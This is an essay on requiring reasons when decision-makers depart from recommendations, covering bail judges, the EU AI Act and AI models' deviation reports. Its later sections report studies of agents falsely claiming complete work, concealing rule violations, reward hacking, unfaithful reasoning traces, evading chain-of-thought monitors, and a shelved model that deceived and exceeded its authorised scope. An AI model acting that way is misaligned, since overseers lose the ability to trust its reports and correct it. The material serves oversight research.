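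On the form, judges should state what fact the risk score is missing and how it affects the risk of flight or a new offence. "Has a place in residential treatment from Monday" would meet this requirement, but "flight risk" would not. The form would be less effective against racial bias, since a judge influenced by race is unlikely to write that down and may not be aware of it.

The city's court officers already recorded aggravating factors in about 10% of cases, usually that the defendant seemed to threaten the community. These factors predicted misconduct particularly well, yet the weaker judges gave them too little weight. At least some of the judges' errors came from neglecting reasons that someone else had recorded, and asking judges to write more reasons would not directly fix that.

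A court could also use outcomes to decide whose overrides need the most scrutiny. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits all judges, because the best judges improve on the algorithm and most would do better to follow it. But evaluating an individual judge takes many cases and the kind of statistical work described above. A simple log of reasons and outcomes would mislead, because when a judge wrongly jails a defendant, no one sees how the defendant would have behaved if released.

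### When only disagreement needs a reason

Most reason requirements apply only to overrides, and critics object that this pushes people to accept bad recommendations. The argument runs as follows:

1. The recommendation is sometimes wrong, and the person using it can sometimes tell.
2. The rule makes disagreement cost time and exposes the person to questions, while agreement costs nothing.
3. If a decision turns out badly, someone who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever supplied it. Someone who overrode it has signed a statement taking responsibility.
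4. People take these personal costs into account.
5. Agreement therefore becomes the safe choice, including in some cases where the person knows or suspects that the model is wrong.

The first premise holds for at least the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm, and Poland illustrates the second. Stories in Albright's paper support the claim about blame. Judges in New York City routinely said that they released people only because the law forced them to. After someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist found it hard to imagine letting someone leave after an algorithm had rated that person high risk.

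Experiments with mock jurors suggest the same. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants saw doctors who followed an AI system's advice to give standard care as less liable than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told participants about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in a scan. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI system had spotted the abnormality than when it had missed it too.

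These experiments tested the effect of disagreeing with AI, but not the effect of writing down the reason. A good written reason might protect the person who overrides the AI by showing that the decision had a basis at the time. The experiments are also of limited relevance to courts, because American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings and worry about reputation and re-election instead.

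The conclusion doesn't always follow. Judges in Kentucky had some protection if they agreed with the score, but they still disagreed about two-thirds of the time because they had an even stronger incentive to do so. The objection is most worrying where the person has little stake in the outcome and a superior monitors departures, as in Poland. The harm depends on how often the person would have been right to depart from the score. If most overrides are as poor as those of the bail judges, some excess agreement may be acceptable, at least until conditions change and the score becomes less accurate.

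Sometimes the imbalance is deliberate. Nine Kentucky counties piloted a schedule of standard bail amounts for certain non-violent, mostly first offences. Judges could freely set bail below the schedule but had to record reasons for going above it, which gave the defendant something to appeal. Requiring reasons only for overriding software can instead place the burden on the more lenient choice. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants with the highest score for new crime automatically received a recommendation of detention. If judges there had to explain only their overrides, they would need a reason to release these defendants but not to detain them.

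### Making agreement cost something too

The most direct reply is to require reasons for agreement as well. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to justify every choice accepted fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, but they had only eight suggestions to consider. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), pretrial hearings last two to five minutes. One Polish office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day soon after profiling began, so spending one minute on a reason for each would have taken at least an hour a day. Under that pressure, officials would probably explain most agreements by writing "agree with score".

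Asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements takes less effort than asking on all of them, but a small sample leaves most of the imbalance between overriding and agreeing in place. If an explanation takes effort c, and the system asks for one on every override and on a share p of agreements, overriding takes (1 − p)c more effort on average. A 10% sample therefore leaves 90% of the imbalance. To remove it, the organisation would have to sample overrides at the same rate, and would then lose most of the reasons it wanted. A compromise would be to ask for one short fact in every override and a full explanation in a random tenth of all cases. The system should announce the request only after the person has decided, or people will think harder only when they know they are in the sample.

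Another option is to have people record their own judgment before they see the score. A Kentucky officer could have described the case, asked the judge for a provisional decision, and then given the risk level. When making the provisional decision, the judge would not know whether it would count as an override. The log would also include cases in which the judge's provisional decision differed from the score but the judge then followed the score, which an ordinary override log omits. An organisation could later check whether those changes improved the decisions.

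People may cling to a judgment once they have recorded it, even when the score is better. Recording a judgment would also help little in a system like Poland's, where counsellors enter most of the answers and can learn to guess the result. The practice seems best suited to decisions in which the person has independent information and can form a view within a minute or two.

### Oversight policies and their legal duties

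In a 2022 survey of human oversight policies, Green suggests that asking individuals to catch an algorithm's mistakes may be the wrong plan. Green argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem legitimate, because officials can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person has the final say. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and let the public review that case before going ahead.

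This criticism applies well to Poland. Counsellors had to justify changing a single profile, while the ministry refused to publish how the scoring worked until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. A reason log could still have served Green's purpose if the ministry had been required to respond to it. If counsellors could have written "homeless, no matching answer" without fear of inspection, a few weeks of entries would have revealed a fault in the questionnaire. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on American courts, makes the related complaint that the debate about risk assessment has neglected how judges use it in practice.

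The EU's AI Act relies heavily on oversight by individuals. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

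Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that others can trace how the systems worked and identify risks. Providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the log must also record who verified the result.

None of these articles requires a person to give a reason for overriding the output or for following it. An office could comply by training its staff, giving them a button to reject the score and logging each case. Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons. It gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not the official agreed with the system. But the right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects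 that the person considers harmful. The explanation also comes on request, after the decision, so an official who kept no notes will have to reconstruct the reason.

The Act's oversight and logging duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include many in policing, the courts and public benefits. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Organisations still have time to add a reason field to the systems they are preparing, though the Act does not require one.

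### Kentucky's proposal on sentencing

In September 2026, WUKY's *Kentucky lawmaker seeking more info on how judges weigh sentencing decisions* reported that Jason Nemes, a Republican state representative from Louisville, was drafting a bill that would require judges to explain any sentence above or below the level the legislature recommends. Sentences would still have to stay within existing legal limits. Judges would be explaining departures from a recommended sentence rather than from a risk score, although the 2011 law already tells them to consider a risk assessment at sentencing.

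Nemes argues that two people with the same conviction and criminal history can receive very different sentences depending on the county or the judge. The proposal covers departures in both directions, and Nemes says many on the left support it as protection against racial disparities.

Unlike the phone calls about bail, these explanations would be meant for voters. Nemes wants voters to see how the judges they elect behave, and believes that some judges in the Louisville district are too lenient. If Stevenson and Doleac are right about voters, this audience will treat lenient and harsh departures differently. A lenient sentence followed by a new crime makes news, and reporters could quote the judge's written reason, but an unnecessarily long sentence rarely leads to anything they can cover. The rule might well make sentences more consistent by making the lenient judges harsher. Review by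 an appeal court would put more equal pressure on both kinds of departure, if both defendants and prosecutors could appeal.

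## How AI systems are told and trained to report deviations

Judges and employment counsellors explain their departures because a law or a ministry requires it. An AI model's duty to explain comes from its developer, which publishes a description of how the model should behave and then trains it to behave that way. Users need different explanations for different kinds of deviation.

### Four kinds of AI deviation

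In an open refusal, the model declines a task and the user can see that it has. In a partial completion, it does only part of the work. With a changed method, it pursues the user's goal in a different way from the one instructed. A covert departure is one that the model conceals in its report or leaves out.

Partial completion easily becomes covert deviation if the agent doesn't report it accurately. For example, an agent might read 31 of 40 files and report reading all 40. It may do this to hide a shortcut, or it may have lost track of what it read and not intend to deceive.

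A useful report includes the instruction, what the model did instead, the reason, and what the user can do about it. The table's examples of refusal, partial completion and changed method adapt cases from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. The covert example is invented.

| Kind | Instruction | What the model did instead | Reason | What the user can do |
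|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Print a whole copyrighted book | Offered a summary | Copyright | Take the summary or get the book elsewhere |
| Partial completion | Rename the variables in a long file | Renamed those in the first part | Limit on message length | Reply "continue" |
| Changed method | Delete old promotional emails | Archived them | Deletion is hard to undo | Check the archive, then delete it |
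| Covert departure, reported late | Review 40 files | Reviewed 31 and reported 40 | Lost track of its reading | Have someone review the other nine |

When an AI refuses a task, the user already knows it has deviated, so the reason and the next step matter most. When it completes only part of a task, the user mainly needs an exact list of what is missing. A changed method can be the hardest deviation to notice, because the result may look just as the user expected.

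Agents often do not even report that their work is incomplete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Runs with such overclaiming were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted than runs in which the agent opened every file.

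Some false reports come from agents that had evidence of success at something other than the assigned task. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done." It had uploaded them to the wrong copy of the project, so the proposal that the user wanted to update did not change. If the agent had not detected its mistake, a rule requiring reasons for deviations would not have helped. Claims that overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

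*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) looks at what agents report after breaking a rule in a simulated workplace. For the six models that broke rules most often, the researchers judged 119 final reports:

| Final report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported compliance | 49 | 41% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 44 | 37% |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 17 | 14% |
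| Disclosed the violation without justifying it | 7 | 6% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 2% |

Only 17 of the reports would have satisfied a requirement to state reasons. Another 44 contained enough for a reader who knew the rule to spot the violation, but a busy reader could miss it. The models that wrote these reports are fairly small, with 12 to 120 billion parameters, and each of the other six models in the comparison disclosed its violations in most runs, so poor reports are not an unavoidable feature of language models.

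Better disclosure changes what supervisors do. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* tested this by giving simulated supervisors either facts that an agent's report had omitted or a reminder of facts they already had. The omitted facts changed the supervisors' next instructions 18.9 percentage points more often than the reminders did (95% CI 10.2 to 28.0). However, the new instructions seldom addressed the omitted fact explicitly, and the experiment did not show that the final work improved. Many tasks were already solved by then, which left little to improve. Supervisors might also make more use of such facts if the agent suggested what to do about them.

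### Robots that could refuse

Robotics researchers worked on machines that refuse and explain themselves before language models could do office work. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, proposed that a robot should run through a series of questions before obeying a command:

- Do I know how to do it?
- Am I physically able to do it?
- Can I do it now, given my other goals?
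- Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
- Would it break any rule or norm?

If an answer rules the action out, the robot declines and says why. In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot on a table to walk forward. The robot declined, saying that there was nothing to support it beyond the edge. The person promised to catch it, and the robot then walked. Because the robot gave its reason, the person could supply the missing fact. Similarly, when a planner gives a promotion as the reason for an override, a manager can point out that the software has already counted it.

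In *AI Rebel Agents* (2018), Alexandra Coman and David Aha extended the idea to agents that reject goals or plans, or object to what other agents are doing. They treated refusal as a process that includes the events leading up to it and its later effects on the relationship.

Briggs and Scheutz's robot could hardly give a false reason for refusing, because the reason it gave was the check that had failed. A language model has no such list of checks, so its stated reason can differ from what caused the refusal.

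### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's fixed root rules come first, followed by its system rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. The Model Spec has no single rule on reporting deviations, but several rules cover particular cases.

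| Situation | Must the model disclose the deviation? | Must it give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| It has acted against the chain of command | Yes, by stopping and alerting a person | Not explicitly |
| It is unable to fulfil an instruction | Yes | Not explicitly |
| The task needs more authority than the user granted | Yes, before going further | Not explicitly |
| Local law requires leaving something out | Yes, in every response affected | Yes |
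| A safety rule excludes part of the answer | Yes | Usually, in brief |
| The user states an illicit purpose | Yes, by refusing | No |
| A higher-ranking instruction overrides the user's | Not always | No |
| An answer would reveal confidential information | Not always | No |

The Spec's most explicit duty to give a reason applies when the model leaves out content because of local law. The model must then state what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. If an agent has already broken its instructions, the Spec requires it to raise an alarm but not to explain itself. A broader honesty rule partly covers this case, since it forbids the model from withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent that deleted a database would probably have to explain itself under that rule.

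The rule to stop and alert a person is in the section on honesty, which developers and users can override by explicit instruction. The rule about staying within an agreed scope is stricter because it is a root rule, which nobody can switch off in a conversation. The model may not step outside the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It has to tell the user and ask for approval.

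One example in the Spec shows that a model may depart from a request without saying so. A developer has set up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the approved response, the tutor cheerfully starts working through the problem with the student. The student can probably tell that the tutor has not obeyed, but gets neither a refusal nor a reason. This seems harmless for homework, but a company that wants a complete log of deviations would have to add its own rule to capture such cases.

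Developers who use a model inside other software also need to include a place for reports in the output format. If a developer asks for code only, the model should return only code, even when it detects a possible bug that nobody asked it to fix. If it has to refuse, it should do so within the required format if the format allows it, and otherwise break the format. A field for deviations and reasons would let the model report them without breaking the format.

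These rules come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. They mention no change to the rules on noncompliance, although both updates also included minor edits.

### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and describes itself as crucial to training. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes its rule that when Claude declines, it should be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector", but doesn't need to share its reasons if it thinks that would be unwise.

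If Claude helps, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It must not deliberately give a weaker answer while implying that it is doing its best. According to the commentary, this is a good rule for people too.

When Claude declines a request, Anthropic's constitution requires it to say so, but not to explain why. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Under the constitution's stricter rules for serious misconduct, Claude should report any rogue behaviour of its own to the people it answers to, even if they haven't asked, and be open with them about its reasoning.

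The two companies differ mainly in their default for ordinary refusals. An OpenAI model should usually give a brief reason, while Claude may decide whether to give one. Neither rule guarantees that anyone learns a reason the model withholds. If Claude declines part of a task without saying why, a reason log would show the deviation but no reason for it, and a reviewer could not tell whether Claude was being prudent or evasive.

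### Why a model might withhold its reason

The reason for a refusal can itself be dangerous information. If someone asks about mixing three chemicals, explaining exactly why the model won't answer may confirm that the mixture works as a weapon. OpenAI points out that even without explanations, a determined person could ask many questions and learn from which ones the model refuses. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million. When the model must protect information, OpenAI's Model Spec therefore allows it to answer as if it did not know.

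Giving a reason can also reveal private information about other people. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that knew privately that a colleague did not want to work with someone called Bob. Many of them turned down one task and chose another, and the honest explanation was that the first task would have paired the colleague with Bob. The agents' instructions prohibited disclosing personal information, but 41 of the 135 agents that chose the other task revealed the colleague's preference, usually as their reason.

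The researchers then varied how strictly the instructions protected confidential information, using seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71% of agents revealed the preference. With the ordinary instruction 29% did, and with the strictest only 1%. However, the agents also deceived people more when the instructions protected the preference, and many evidently made something up when pressed to explain.

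That result supports letting a model withhold its reason, provided that it can say it is withholding one. "I can't take this task, and I can't share the reason" is honest and protects the colleague. A form that requires a reason, with no option to decline, encourages the model to disclose private information or lie. The agents in the experiment usually recognised at the start of a run what they should keep private, but then disclosed it under procedural pressure.

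The argument is weaker when the model withholds its reason from everyone. If the robot on the table had refused without explaining why, it would have stayed there, because the person would not have known what to promise. Unexplained refusals also make it harder to detect a biased or malfunctioning model. An organisation can avoid much of this by telling the user about the deviation and what to do next, and sending the reason instead to a reviewer who has permission to read it. In the Bob case, that reviewer might be someone in human resources.

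### Training against covert action

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train models not to act covertly.

They began with a short set of principles. The model must take no covert actions and must not strategically deceive anyone. It should share its reasoning, its intentions and any information relevant to safety without waiting for someone to ask. When the ban on covert action seems to conflict with another instruction, it should ask a person for guidance instead of granting itself an exception. Training then went roughly as follows:

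1. The researchers gave a model tasks that tempted it to act covertly, together with the principles, and had it reason about how they applied before answering.
2. They kept the examples in which the reasoning and the answer followed the principles.
3. They trained the model on these examples with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall and apply them unaided.
4. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that score well. A second model, which could see the principles, did the scoring.

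The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

Part of that improvement may come from models recognising tests. After training, the models more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating them. The researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate of covert action and that its absence raised the rate. The rate could therefore be higher than 0.4% in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Some serious failures also remained after training.

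The experiment also doesn't show how much the requirement to give reasons contributed. The principles banned covert action and required the model to share its reasoning, and the headline figures measure their combined effect. The ban might account for nearly all of that effect. Researchers could test this by training one model on the ban alone and another on both principles, then comparing how often each covertly deviates from instructions and how useful its reports are.

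### Confessions

OpenAI's later method accepts that a model will sometimes break instructions and tries to make it admit this. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report after its answer:

1. The model answers the user, and training scores the answer in the usual way.
2. The system asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each of them, and notes anything uncertain.
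3. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. This score has no effect on the score for the answer.

Keeping the scores separate matters because a single score would reward dishonesty. If a model earned 10 points by cheating on a coding test and lost 8 of them by admitting it, training would favour silence. With separate scores, the model keeps the 10 points whatever it confesses and earns separate points for an honest confession. Safety reporting systems similarly let pilots report mistakes without fear of punishment.

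In evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model breaks instructions and how often it hides doing so. A model that breaks instructions in 44% of cases and hides a tenth of its violations reaches 4.4%, and so does one that breaks them in 5% of cases and hides 88% of its violations. Anyone who relies on confessions therefore also needs to know what share of violations the model admits. The researchers describe the gain from training as modest, because the model often confessed honestly even without it.

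A confession covers two parts of a useful report well, the instruction and whether the model followed it. It is less suited to explaining why the model deviated or telling the user what to do next. It also can't reveal a violation the model hasn't noticed, such as an upload to the wrong copy of a project. Because it doesn't prevent the violation, it may come too late if the action is irreversible.

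### Training a separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes the separation further by training a model to play a second role, an observer that answers any question about what the assistant has done. Training rewards the observer when its answers match the assistant's behaviour. Developers can then ask the observer whether the assistant cheated or flattered the user, instead of waiting for a standard report.

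The researchers tested an observer based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, on five kinds of misbehaviour detection that it had not trained on. They measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen run with misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen run without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
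|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant itself to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracles, which interpret the model's internal state | 0.796 |

The observer puts about 9% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 14% for honesty training and 17% for a transcript reader. This is a useful improvement, but the observer is still far from accurate enough to replace a log of what the assistant did. On average, training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor by every other method.

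Rewards that depend on verified answers work less well for stated reasons, because a trainer can check whether the assistant skipped a file more easily than why it did. Training may therefore simply teach the assistant to give reasons that sound right.

Models are also poor at predicting their own deviations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran language models through nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well, at 0.28. More capable models showed no detectable gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

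Training models on records of their own behaviour taught them to make some narrow predictions, but this ability did not transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour they were predicting. A company should therefore not rely on asking an agent in advance which instructions it is likely to break. Reporting deviations afterwards, through confessions or observers, is easier because the assistant has already done the work and a reviewer can check the reports against the record.

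### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

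It is especially bad if a model exceeds its authority more often and also reports it less often, because the effects multiply. Suppose one model exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and fails to report 10% of those cases. Unreported departures then occur in 0.2% of tasks. If its successor exceeds its authority in 4% of tasks and fails to report 30% of those cases, the figure is 1.2%, six times as high. A log of only the reported departures would show a much smaller increase, from 1.8% to 2.8% of tasks.

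*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Users of such a model would watch fewer of its steps and depend more on its final reports.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to be an improvement. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A good result for one model evidently does not guarantee a good result for the next, even when their version numbers are close.

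OpenAI had also raised its standards in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and how it strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. A stricter threshold may have contributed to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can't explain why the model did worse than its predecessor on the same kinds of test.

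Monitoring may not catch everything a model leaves out of its reports. OpenAI uses other models to read the reasoning its models write before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so, but not that it does in ordinary work.

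## Whether an AI's stated reason is the real one

An agent that archives promotional emails instead of deleting them, as in the earlier example, may say it did so because deletion is hard to undo. The real cause might be that a previous message in the conversation mentioned archiving, and the agent's command log would look the same either way.

A stated reason is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision. A reason can be plausible without being faithful, as "deletion is hard to undo" would convince a reader whatever made the agent archive the emails. An unfaithful reason isn't necessarily dishonest, because a model may give a false reason without intending to deceive. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes the explanation that its training makes likely, and it may be sincerely mistaken, as a witness can be. An unfaithful reason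 alone doesn't establish bad faith, which requires concealment.

### Before, during and after the decision

An agent can state its reason before it acts, which gives the user a chance to object. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer, and this text can affect what the model does next. An explanation written after the action can't have influenced it, and the model writes it knowing what it has done. Most entries in a reason log will probably be written afterwards.

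A stated reason can be unfaithful even when the model writes it before its answer, because the model may already have settled on that answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a reasoning trace can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the trace mentions it |
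| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't reflect that computation | Alter the trace, and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning, and see whether performance falls |

The hint test matters most for reason requirements because it checks whether an explanation leaves out a known influence. Researchers can apply it to explanations the AI gives afterwards as well as to reasoning traces.

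### How the hint test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with an added hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Pick out the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the stated reason makes clear that the hint was the main cause.

The experimenter knows one true cause of the switch without having to look inside the model, because only the hint has changed. Suppose a model answers 200 questions both ways, with these results:

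| | Reason credits the hint | Reason doesn't credit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the hinted answer | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Didn't switch | 15 | 135 | 150 |

The model's stated reason mentions the hint's influence in 20 of the 50 cases where the hint changed the answer (40%). In the other 30 cases, which are 15% of all answers, the reader does not learn that the hint changed the answer. In 15 of the 150 cases where the answer did not switch (10%), the stated reason attributes the answer to a hint that made no difference.

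Those false admissions matter because a model that blamed the hint every time would score 100% on the first measure while telling the reader nothing. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) therefore uses a score that combines both kinds of accuracy. The share of real influences that a monitor detects is multiplied by the share of cases without influence that it correctly clears, and the score is the square root of the result. If the monitor relies on the model's stated reasons, the model in the example scores √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60, and a model that always blamed the hint would score zero.

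Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a single comparison is unreliable. Suppose a model chooses A in 9 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 21 of 30 with it. The hint probably accounts for about 12 of the 21, but nobody can say which 12, and an explanation that omits the hint could be accurate for the other nine. The evaluation in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) collects 30 responses with each hint and 30 without. It uses separate responses to choose the questions on which the hint matters and to score the model, because reusing the same ones would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

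Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that reports following the professor may still leave out other influences that the test did not check for.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by arranging the correct answers to the sample questions in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers but never appeared in their explanations. According to Hase and Potts, the models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed predetermined.

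Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, applied the test to models that write long reasoning traces. The researchers put six kinds of hint into exam questions and graduate-level science questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hints were longer than those that mentioned them, so a long explanation is not a sign of honesty. Reinforcement learning that rewarded models for exploiting hints made them rely on the hints more, but their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

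Those two models are now old. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In such cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

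Small differences between models mean little in these tests, because researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too wide for this disagreement to explain.

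Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress these admissions in their answers, though the answers may omit them only because they are short and leave most things out. Either way, an organisation that logs only the answers would miss most of the admissions.

Whether a model reports using a hint also depends on the hint's content. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, they might often log obstacles as reasons but rarely mention shortcuts that happened to work.

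OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which a second model read Astra's reasoning traces and answered questions about what Astra had done, including whether a planted change had influenced Astra's answer. For most trace lengths, the second model was less accurate with Astra's traces than with those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so.

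A few failures remained even when the two models' traces were equally long. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Astra's final answers did mention the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Young's models disclosed more in their traces than in their answers. Neither text is therefore reliably the better one to read, and an organisation should test the model it uses. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a trick for getting around a constraint as ordinary tidying. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

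Developers are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of tests for all three problems in the table. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in its more powerful models.

Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be how the model actually decides such questions. Models that write long reasoning traces were more faithful, but not entirely so.

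The experiment closest to a reason requirement is in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026). The researchers inserted a false thought into the model's reasoning trace, telling it to leave out something the user would expect, for example to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted the name. The inserted thoughts affected what the models wrote, but the models didn't disclose this reason.

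Most of the other tests use multiple-choice questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents that depart from instructions. Researchers could adapt the method by asking an agent to review 40 files, with and without a message that its computing budget is nearly used up. If the agent skips more files when it sees the message but says it skipped them because they were irrelevant, its stated reason is unfaithful.

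### Training models to name the real reason

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training through a flaw in how the score works. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make a model admit this when it happens. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta:

1. They found answers that followed a hint without mentioning it.
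2. They had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the model's reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence, and trained the model on the edited versions.
3. They put the model through reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward, which paid for the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it.

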